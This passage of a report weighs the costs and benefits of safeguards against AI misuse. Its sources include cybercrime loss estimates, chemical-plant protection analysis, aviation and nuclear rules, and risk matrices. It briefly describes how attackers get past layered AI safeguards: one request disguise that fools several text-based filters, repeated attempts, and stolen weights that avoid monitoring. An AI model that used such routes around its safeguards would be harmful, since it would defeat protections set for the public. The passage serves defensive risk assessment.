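Here *N* is the number of catastrophes in the period and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on the number of catastrophes, the average of *X* is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss, as in the formula for expected annual loss. The model also describes the spread around that average, which the simple formula leaves out. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of those who price them.

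One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others, whereas the terrorism scenarios are narrow and local. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already price the kinds of damage AI might cause, regardless of the cause, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks but less convincing for biological attacks, because the Treasury specifies the number of deaths and injuries in its scenarios and the insurers price the result. For an engineered epidemic, an assessor mainly needs to estimate the death toll, and actuaries at a property insurer have no special knowledge of that.

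Insured losses can also be a small part of the total. The US Treasury cites estimates that the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 caused $4 billion in economic losses but only $60 million in insured ones. The exercise estimates the losses from an attack but not its likelihood. An AI version would be a cheap way to improve one of the estimates a decision needs, provided that epidemiologists supplied the casualty figures and somebody added the uninsured losses.

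### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Harm is hard to value even when it happens every day, as cybercrime does. In 2024, Americans and some foreign victims reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion spent on defence.

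Most of the gap arises because the figures cover different victims and different costs. The FBI hears mainly from American victims, and only from those who file a complaint. A former head of its complaint centre estimated that 10–12% do. Multiplying the FBI's total by 10 to account for unreported crimes, and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's, gives about $630 billion. If victims instead reported 90% of crimes, the result would be about $70 billion. The estimate therefore changes ninefold depending on the assumed reporting rate, and it excludes repairs and defence in both cases. For these reasons, Lukosiute and colleagues based their estimate on broad surveys of losses among businesses and individuals, plus figures for security spending.

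Suppose AI would raise cybercrime losses by 2%, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would prevent the whole increase.

| Measure of yearly losses | Total | A 2% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, low end | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, central estimate | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, high end | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
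| Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast for 2025 | $10.5 trillion | $210 billion |

The safeguard fails the test only on the FBI's figure, which is a minimum and so can't justify rejecting the safeguard. The highest figure isn't reliable either. According to Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures has been compounding it upward from $3 trillion in 2015, so it is closer to an extrapolation than a measurement. It also includes reputational harm and stolen intellectual property, which Lukosiute and colleagues left out as too hard to measure.

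Checking afterwards whether the safeguard worked would be difficult. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too incomplete to show a gradual increase caused by AI. A tenfold rise in losses would be obvious, but a 20% rise, or $100 billion a year, could be impossible to distinguish from changes in reporting and definitions.

### Common errors in adding up harm

The $500 billion is the harm from all cybercrime, with or without AI, so a developer that used it as the cost of its model's misuse would be counting gross harm. Anterola and colleagues use it only as the baseline for measuring the harm AI adds. Estimates of severity need to subtract a baseline just as estimates of likelihood do. If an attack on a hospital would have killed 10 people anyway and Model X helps the attackers kill 14, the model has added four deaths, even if it was closely involved in the other ten.

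Double counting is easy to miss because published figures often combine several costs. HSE's £2,264,000 already includes lost output and medical care, so the "other costs" in the hospital table have to exclude both for people who die. An assessor who assigns a value to each stolen personal record and then adds the fraud committed with those records may also count the same loss twice. Similarly, if a bank buys better security because of AI, the assessor can count that expense as part of the harm or as part of the cost of a mitigation, but not both.

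People also mistake the worst case they can imagine for the expected one. Insurance Journal describes a 2015 study by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, of a cyberattack that leaves 93 million Americans without power. The study put the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused. Such an outcome belongs in the range of estimates, weighted by its probability. In the hospital table, treating the nationwide attack as the expected outcome would overstate the average death toll more than seventyfold, and leaving it out would understate the average by almost three quarters.

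## Estimating what a measure would prevent and what it would cost

A measure against the hospital attack alone could prevent at most the expected annual loss from that attack each year. A real measure prevents less, because it stops only some attackers and some of those will find another way. It also has drawbacks, many of which affect people who never meant any harm.

### Where a measure can act

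*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into stages, called the misuse chain. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need, then uses them to cause harm, and then other people respond. A measure can act at any of these stages.

| Stage | What a measure can do | Example for the hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the capability | Keep the group from getting the skills, tools or materials it needs | Filters and identity checks on Model X |
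| The harmful act | Limit the damage as the attack happens | Separate networks for each hospital, and backups of patient records |
| The consequences | Punish the attackers, compensate the victims, change the rules | Prosecution, and new security rules for other hospitals |

Measures at the first stage don't have to involve AI, because most misuse also depends on other things. For example, a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look real, so a platform can obstruct it by checking identities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also emphasises in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that society-wide measures are needed alongside developers' own safeguards.

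Measures that act early in a misuse scenario tend to block more legitimate use than later ones. A developer whose model is asked how to break into a network often can't tell whether the user is a criminal or a security consultant, while a hospital that finds a stranger copying its patient records has much less doubt. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give the example of a ban on any text about violence, which would also stop people from writing or analysing novels.

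They therefore prefer later measures where those work. They think restricting a capability is most justified when later measures are too weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects honest users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Nobody has a reliable defence against one after launch, so governments restrict access to them. Some early measures also make later ones more effective. For example, a developer's records of what its model produces may not block any attack, but they could help the police find the attacker.

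### Misuse prevented and legitimate use lost

Almost any restriction on misuse also prevents some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and measure it by multiplying two ratios:

**Harm prevented ÷ legitimate value lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio**

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage of the harm that the measure removes divided by the percentage of the legitimate value that it removes. (The paper's prose inverts the second ratio, but its formula is correct.) The targetedness ratio depends on how often the measure catches each kind of use and how much difference it makes to the uses it catches.

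Suppose honest users send a model 10 million biology requests a year, worth £1 each on average. Attackers send 100, which lead to £50,000 of harm each. The value ratio is £5 million of harm divided by £10 million of legitimate value, or 0.5. A filter blocks 80% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the honest ones. Half of the attackers it stops get the same help elsewhere, while an honest user loses the full value of a blocked request. The targetedness ratio is therefore (80 ÷ 2) × (50 ÷ 100), or 20. The product of the two ratios is 10, which means the filter prevents ten times as much harm (£2 million) as the legitimate value it destroys (£200,000).

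With a value ratio below 1, withdrawing the model would do more harm than good, but the filter could still be worthwhile. For every attacker's request it blocks, it also blocks 2,500 honest ones, worth £2,500 in total. Stopping the attacker's request saves £25,000 on average.

The product leaves out what the filter costs to build and run. If that is £1 million a year, the filter has a net benefit of £800,000, but at £3 million it has a net loss of £1.2 million. A favourable tradeoff is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify the filter. Anderljung and Hazell argue that greater harm justifies a higher fixed cost for designing a precise measure. A filter can be more precise if it looks for patterns across a user's requests, since someone who repeatedly asks for dangerous material is more likely to be an attacker than someone who asks once.

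### How chemical plants credit their protections

The 80% catch rate doesn't measure how much the filter adds to existing protections. Chemical engineers handle this problem with layer of protection analysis. They take the rate at which something goes wrong and multiply it by each protection's probability of failing when needed.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example based on the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot where a petrol tank overflowed. Workers fill a tank from a ship 50 times a year, and 1 time in 200 they connect the wrong tank, which may already be full, so this mistake happens 0.25 times a year. An overflow leads to this kind of explosion only if the weather is calm (a 3% chance) and something ignites the vapour (80%). Three protections each fail 10% of the time: an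 alarm that alerts the control room, a second worker who checks the fuel level, and an automatic cut-off.

**0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 explosions a year**

Without the cut-off, there would be 60 explosions per million years instead of 6, so the cut-off prevents 54. A fourth protection that was just as reliable would prevent only 5.4 more. Similarly, a filter that would be very valuable on an unprotected AI model may add little to one that already has several safeguards, so the scenario's definition has to list the defences in place.

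The wrong tank is also only one of five causes in Chambers' example. Together, the five would cause about 22 explosions per million years, while the target is 0.1. Meeting the target would require another protection that fails at most about once in 220 times. An engineer who looked only at the most frequent cause would accept one that fails once in 60 times. Similarly, an AI developer that checks each route to a harm separately may find every route tolerable even though the total risk is too high.

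### When protections share a weakness

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. In Chambers' example, the alarm gets its reading from the gauge that workers use to fill the tank. If the gauge sticks, the alarm won't sound, so Chambers doesn't count the alarm as a protection when a faulty gauge is the cause.

Fuel companies did not always take such care after Buncefield. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes an analysis in which one worker read the gauge and another confirmed the reading. The analysts gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, which was optimistic even for one person, and multiplied these to get one in a million. But people who work together share habits and trust each other, so the second check might add almost nothing. The combined error rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000, a thousand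 times the claimed figure.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) identifies five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training to change the model's behaviour, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. The first four can act as layers of protection, while testing mainly helps a developer choose and improve them.

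Imagine a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and automatically monitors accounts for suspicious conversations. Each safeguard misses 10% of attackers. If the failures were independent, 1 in 1,000 attackers would get past all three. But all three rely on recognising dangerous text. If half of each safeguard's failures come from one way of disguising a request that fools them all, the calculation changes:

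**Chance that all fail ≈ chance of the shared failure + product of the separate failures = 0.05 + 0.05³ ≈ 5%**

That is 50 times the first estimate. Halving the separate failures would hardly change it, and neither would adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness. An identity check would help more because it doesn't depend on how a request is worded. But a thief who copied the model's weights could avoid the filter, the monitoring and the identity check.

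The problem is worse with attackers than in a fuel depot, because attackers look for the shared weakness and can keep trying. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have had about a 7% chance. A developer could then truthfully report that its system blocks about 93% of attempts, even though about half of the attackers who try 10 times get through. Closing accounts after a few suspicious requests may help more than slightly improving a filter, provided attackers can't easily open new accounts.

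Chambers and Pearson list criteria from an engineering standard that an assessor can apply to AI before crediting a safeguard. A protection should be designed for the particular hazard, independent of other protections, dependable, and possible to test regularly. It should also be complete, so an alarm counts only if someone will respond in time and can shut off the fuel. Similarly, a system that flags suspicious accounts needs someone to act on the flags. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have started exploring how to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests, taking into account how well the controls work together. Until those methods mature, the figure produced by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is best treated as the lowest plausible failure rate.

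### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Tests can show how often a safeguard blocks a request, but not how many epidemics it prevents. To estimate the effect on epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was, under various conditions, that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It published the results in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

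| Condition | Median expert estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to perform a key laboratory step | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

By these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the measures remove 0.85 points of that, or about nine tenths. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the study's minimum, that would save an average of 850 lives a year. At HSE's value for a fatality, this is worth about £1.9 billion a year, enough to justify very expensive measures.

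However, the 0.4% figure assumes that developers defend their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards, that they are required to keep the weights of frontier models private, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A single company therefore can't attribute the whole reduction to improving its own filters.

The condition about non-experts is also far from anything observed. Only about 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial, fewer than people had expected. After seeing that result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The measures can't remove risk that AI hasn't added, so their value today may be much smaller. On the other hand, most participants in the earlier study expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting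 test, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. Parry and colleagues found the same 0.3% median for a similar outbreak, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that groups of human experts differ so much on these topics that their estimates are an uncertain baseline for judging those from language models.

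The study is decent evidence that experts think strong measures at several stages would work, and Righetti also concludes that mitigations could significantly reduce the added risk. But the study is poor evidence that they would remove 90% of it. An assessor can test how much the decision depends on that figure. If the package removed only 30% of the added risk in the study's scenario, it would still save about 285 lives a year, worth roughly £650 million. A government could then approve a £200 million package even if it doubted the experts, but a £1 billion package would need better evidence.

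### When attackers switch to another model

The study requires private weights, which rules out an obvious way around a safeguard. In reality, if one developer refuses to help someone, they may get equally good help from another developer's model or from one they can download. This displacement can make an effective safeguard almost worthless.

Suppose attackers use Model X to do £10 million of damage a year that they couldn't do with older tools, and a filter stops 80% of them. If the blocked attackers have no substitute, the filter prevents £8 million of damage. If a freely available model would let them do half as much damage, the filter prevents £4 million. If that model is just as useful to them as Model X, the filter prevents nothing. An assessor who measured Model X's marginal risk against today's rival models has already subtracted the damage those models make possible, and shouldn't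 subtract it again.

Displacement also depends on time. According to the November 2025 update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a model equivalent to Model X becomes available for download after nine months, a filter that would otherwise prevent £8 million of damage a year prevents at most £6 million in total, even if the developer keeps paying for it for years. The filter only postpones the damage if nobody uses those nine months, but the delay could be very valuable if software makers use it to fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

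Not every blocked attacker will switch to a substitute. Running a large model takes equipment and some knowledge, and an impulsive person may give up after a refusal. Anderljung and Hazell similarly think it is worth restricting models that could predict toxic substances, even if some determined people could train their own. The assessor should therefore estimate what share of blocked attackers would switch and how well the substitute would serve them, not just whether one exists.

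Measures outside the model lose much less of their effect when attackers switch to another model. A hospital's backups work whichever model the intruders used, and a DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether AI was involved. If good substitutes for Model X are easy to get, spending on these measures, or on rules that cover every developer, may prevent more harm than spending on another filter for Model X.

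### What a safeguard costs

A developer's own financial records mostly show engineering and computing costs. Designing a safeguard is largely a fixed cost, but running it often costs more as use grows, because a filter may have to process every request and answer. Human review of flagged accounts also costs more as the number of flags rises.

Refusals also make a model less useful, but counting them doesn't measure how much. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, passed some biology queries to a less capable model, so those users lost only the difference in value between its answer and the one they would have had. An update cut the number of these diversions by about 85%. If nearly all the diverted queries were legitimate, the update reduced users' loss by a similar proportion. It would also have raised the targetedness ratio more than sixfold if the safeguards still caught the same share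 of misuse. That condition needs checking, because weakening a filter also reduces refusals.

A customer refused by one developer may go to a competitor. The first developer loses the sale, but the competitor gains the revenue, so the loss to society is only the customer's inconvenience and any difference in quality. A government that counted the whole lost sale would overstate that loss.

Delay is mostly a one-off cost. If a new model would be worth £120 million a year more to its users than the old one, a month of extra safety testing costs them about £10 million. This estimate uses the difference in value rather than the new model's full value, because people can keep using the old one while they wait. Delay can also increase harm if defenders need the new model to find flaws in their own software.

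Loss of privacy is harder to value in money. Anderljung and Hazell note that a database of a model's answers could help trace misuse but would raise privacy concerns, require a lot of computing and sometimes produce false matches. It would also be a new target for thieves. An assessor could ask how large a discount customers would want in return for being monitored, though customers may not know what they would be giving up. If there is no credible figure, it is better to report how many people the measure would monitor, and for how long, than to enter zero.

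Lost research can be the most serious long-term harm of a measure. If academics can't use the most capable models, they can't study those models' weaknesses, and society may be slower to notice the next danger. Exempting vetted researchers reduces this harm but adds checks and waiting time.

Preventing misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. One study that Anderljung and Hazell cite estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. Email would then be much less useful, so spam filters provide much more benefit than just stopping fraud.

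### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Two measures against the same threat can differ greatly in their estimated benefits and costs, as aviation security shows. Stewart and Mueller's 2008 paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared hardened cockpit doors with the armed air marshals who travel on some American flights. Both are meant to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a target, as happened on September 11, 2001.

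Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new security measures, such an attack would happen once a decade and kill 300 people a year on average. They credited checks and intelligence before boarding with removing half of the risk. They split the other half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, the doors, and marshals, at 16.67% each. But they put the chance of marshals being on the hijacked flight at only 10%, so the marshals' share fell to 1.67%.

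| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators typically accepted costs of up to $1–10 million per life saved. The doors met that standard, but the marshals did not, and they would still fail if costs were allowed to reach ten times the benefits, as a gross disproportion factor might allow. About $195 million of the marshals' cost was revenue that airlines lost by giving them free seats, so it didn't appear in the government's budget.

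The percentages are guesses, and no evidence supports the equal split, so Stewart and Mueller checked how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the verdicts. The verdicts held. The doors would still be worth their cost if they removed as little as 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only security measure that worked and stopped every hijacking on the flights they joined. Stewart and Mueller also point out that crew and passengers might hesitate to fight back if they expected a marshal to do it, so adding marshals could weaken another protection.

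Counting only deaths was a bigger omission, because the September 11 attacks also caused huge economic losses. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, included these losses and calculated how often an otherwise successful attack would have to occur for each measure to pay for itself. Air marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would pay for themselves only if there were more than two such attacks a year. A second barrier, to protect the cockpit while its door is open, would do so with only one every 200 years. The model assumes that the layers of security are independent, which Stewart and Mueller acknowledge may not be true, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 400.

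The marshals did badly mainly because they were expensive and absent from most flights. An AI developer would have the same problem if it paid staff to read a small random sample of conversations. Staff who read only the conversations an automated filter flags can review far more of the likely misuse for the same money, although they will miss whatever the filter misses.

Stewart and Mueller's alternative was to cut spending on marshals by three quarters, install the second barriers and double the budget of a programme that trains and arms pilots. This would save about $860 million a year, and they expected any loss of security to be negligible.

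## The rules safety-critical industries use to decide when a risk is low enough

Stewart and Mueller judged each aviation security measure by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Regulators of dangerous industries make the same comparison, but few rely on it alone. Some reject any risk above a fixed limit, whatever its benefits. Others require companies to spend more on safety than the expected harm would justify, or to add a second safeguard even if the first almost never fails.

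| Rule | Where regulators or companies use it | What the assessor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | British workplaces and nuclear sites | The risk is below a fixed limit, and any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Probability classes | Airliner design | Each type of failure is rare enough for its severity, and no single failure can cause a catastrophe |
| Backfit test | Existing US nuclear plants | A proposed change would add substantial protection, at a cost which that protection justifies |
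| Risk matrix | Hospitals, oil companies, the military and many others | Which category of likelihood and which category of severity the risk belongs in |

### ALARP and its limits

The British rule comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In the passage HSE quotes, Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the "sacrifice" of averting it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove that it is. A measure is therefore still required when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should be given.

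HSE applies this test between two limits, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk is unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. The activity must then change or stop, except in unusual circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

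The upper limits rarely affect a decision. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most arguments are therefore about what is reasonably practicable. HSE kept the limits because comparing costs and benefits alone would allow any risk if the benefits were large enough. It also rejected always demanding the best available technology, which would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

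Limits on individual risk can miss an accident that would kill many people but is unlikely to kill any particular one. HSE therefore has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where it treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is a single point on a frequency-number curve, which plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. HSE took the figure from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

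An assessor starts with established good practice and often needs no calculation. For any remaining risk, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, had operators of major chemical sites ask what more they could do and why they had not done it. If several options pass the test, the operator has to choose the one that leaves the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper. HSE ignores the size and finances of the business, so a company can't use a lack of money as a justification.

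The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station. Under those figures, costs could be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public. The withdrawn guidance also had the factor rise with the risk, up to a suggested maximum of 10, but stated that it was unclear how the factor should rise.

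### Applying the gross disproportion test

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses values from 2003 to work through an example of a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year.

| Harm | People affected | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
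| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Under the ordinary net-benefit test, the company would spend no more than £9,283 to eliminate the risk. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If it could halve the risk for £45,000 or eliminate it for £90,000, both options would cost just under ten times their benefit, so with a factor of 10 it would have to eliminate the risk.

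This calculation leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further in the future they are. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs but an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as they become richer. At 1.5%, the £9,283 falls to about £7,700. Discounting benefits at 3.5% too would reduce it to about £6,100, making safety measures look less worthwhile.

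The estimate of how often the plant explodes matters far more. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend £930,000 instead of £93,000. HSE warns that some inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a measure whose cost exceeds the limit by a smaller factor isn't clearly unreasonable, unless the company has already used the most cautious figures. The company might therefore still have to pay for a £150,000 measure, but probably not for a £400,000 one.

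This is one reason HSE says that cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument for refusing a measure. A company also can't use it to justify an intolerable risk or obviously poor engineering, and can use it to justify departing from good practice only if its alternative is at least as effective. The company that produces the estimate would also pay for the measure, so it has an interest in a low figure.

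### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aircraft designers work with limits that get stricter as the consequences get worse. The table shows the classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). European regulators use the same scale.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
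| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours and that about 10% of them resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that every possible failure together met this target would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

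**1 in 10 million ÷ 100 conditions = 1 in a billion per condition**

The limit for each condition therefore depends on the number of conditions. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the total risk the regulators intended. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved safe enough in service, though it says the numbers are not targets for the accident rate. It also says a calculation alone usually can't show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain.

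Under a separate rule, designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. This applies even if they calculate that the chance of the failure is one in a trillion. The only exceptions are failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would agree they won't happen. The FAA also treats several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent, so two computers with the same software fault don't count as two protections against that fault.

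A backup can also be broken without anyone knowing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, the proposal that led to the current rules, describes a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that took off in 1991 with undetected contamination in a valve of a thrust reverser, the device that slows an aircraft after landing. When a short circuit occurred, the reverser deployed in flight and the crash killed 223 people. Designers now have to eliminate hidden failures like this where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. One accepted way is to limit the chance that the hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000. If the second failure has a 1 in a million chance of occurring per flight hour, the combination meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

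### The American test for changing a nuclear plant

Once a US nuclear plant has its licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually has to justify demanding a safety measure, whereas in Britain the operator has to justify refusing one. The NRC's backfit rule, section 50.109 of its reactor regulations, requires it to show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The cost test doesn't apply if the plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements or to provide adequate protection, the legal minimum.

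The NRC assigns a dollar value to each person-rem of radiation exposure that a measure avoids. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC set the value at $2,000 in 1995 and raised it to about $5,200 in 2022. It derives the figure from the value of a statistical life and the estimated risk of harm from each unit of dose.

Suppose an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A new valve that halved that chance would avoid an expected 300 person-rem over 30 years, worth about $1.6 million. If the NRC considered this a substantial increase in protection and there were no other benefits, it could require the valve at a cost of $1 million but not at $5 million. A British regulator that accepted costs of up to 10 times the benefit could require it at either price.

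The test has also affected a rule about deliberate attacks. After September 11, the NRC required designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cooled, or the containment intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC had not quantified the benefits when it made the rule. The agency later proposed dropping the rule because it concluded that the added safety at future reactors wouldn't justify the cost. Any such conclusion depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody can calculate from equipment failure rates.

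The American system is changing. The value per person-rem assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* explains that a May 2025 executive order called both this assumption and the requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" flawed. The NRC proposed new rules on radiation protection and reactor licensing in July 2026 and planned to finalise them in February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If the NRC stopped counting harm from very small doses, measures that mainly prevent such doses would be much harder to justify at the same reactors.

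### Why risk matrices can reverse the ranking

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. The assessor picks one of each, and the colour of the cell where they meet gives the priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. The method is quick, needs no exact figures and gives people from different professions something to discuss.

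*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible damage and 10 pounds as marginal or critical, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

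Better categories might fix this example, but Cox also found a more general problem. Imagine a matrix with two categories on each side, where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is high. The matrix rates a risk high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose that more severe harms are less likely, so that likelihood = 0.75 − severity. A harm with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A harm with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05, so its risk is 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Every risk on this line that the matrix rates medium is smaller than every one it rates low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

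No arrangement of cells can eliminate such errors. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same risk form a curve, while the cells have horizontal and vertical edges. A single cell therefore contains different levels of risk, and two equal risks can fall into cells of different colours. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's finding that three modest requirements, such as that every red risk should be larger than every green one, leave only one way to colour a three-by-three grid. The whole row for the lowest likelihood has to be green, including the cell for the worst harm.

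This is awkward for AI misuse because the worst scenarios usually belong in that cell. The row has to be green because the lowest likelihood category extends down to zero, and even a terrible harm is a small risk if it is unlikely enough. But the cell may also contain a terrible harm with a likelihood just below the next category, which could be the largest risk on the grid. Colouring the cell red would give urgent priority to catastrophes that are practically impossible.

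In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. The researchers found a reversal only after adding invented data points. They concluded that the problem was limited in practice and that organisations should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. The result is only mildly reassuring, because none of the 12 infections fell into the two highest risk categories. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, so the matrix would have been useless for choosing among them.

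Organisations also make avoidable mistakes with risk matrices. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering journal, reports that most of the papers in one review had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Turning the categories into scores doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on how the analyst combines the scores. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, two threats tie when the analyst averages each one's scores, but get 36 and 64 when the analyst multiplies them.

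A risk matrix is still reasonable for a first sorting of many scenarios, especially if each category covers a stated range of numbers. But if each category spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. An assessor who has even rough estimates of likelihood and severity should multiply them rather than convert them to a matrix colour.

### Which numbers fail for AI misuse

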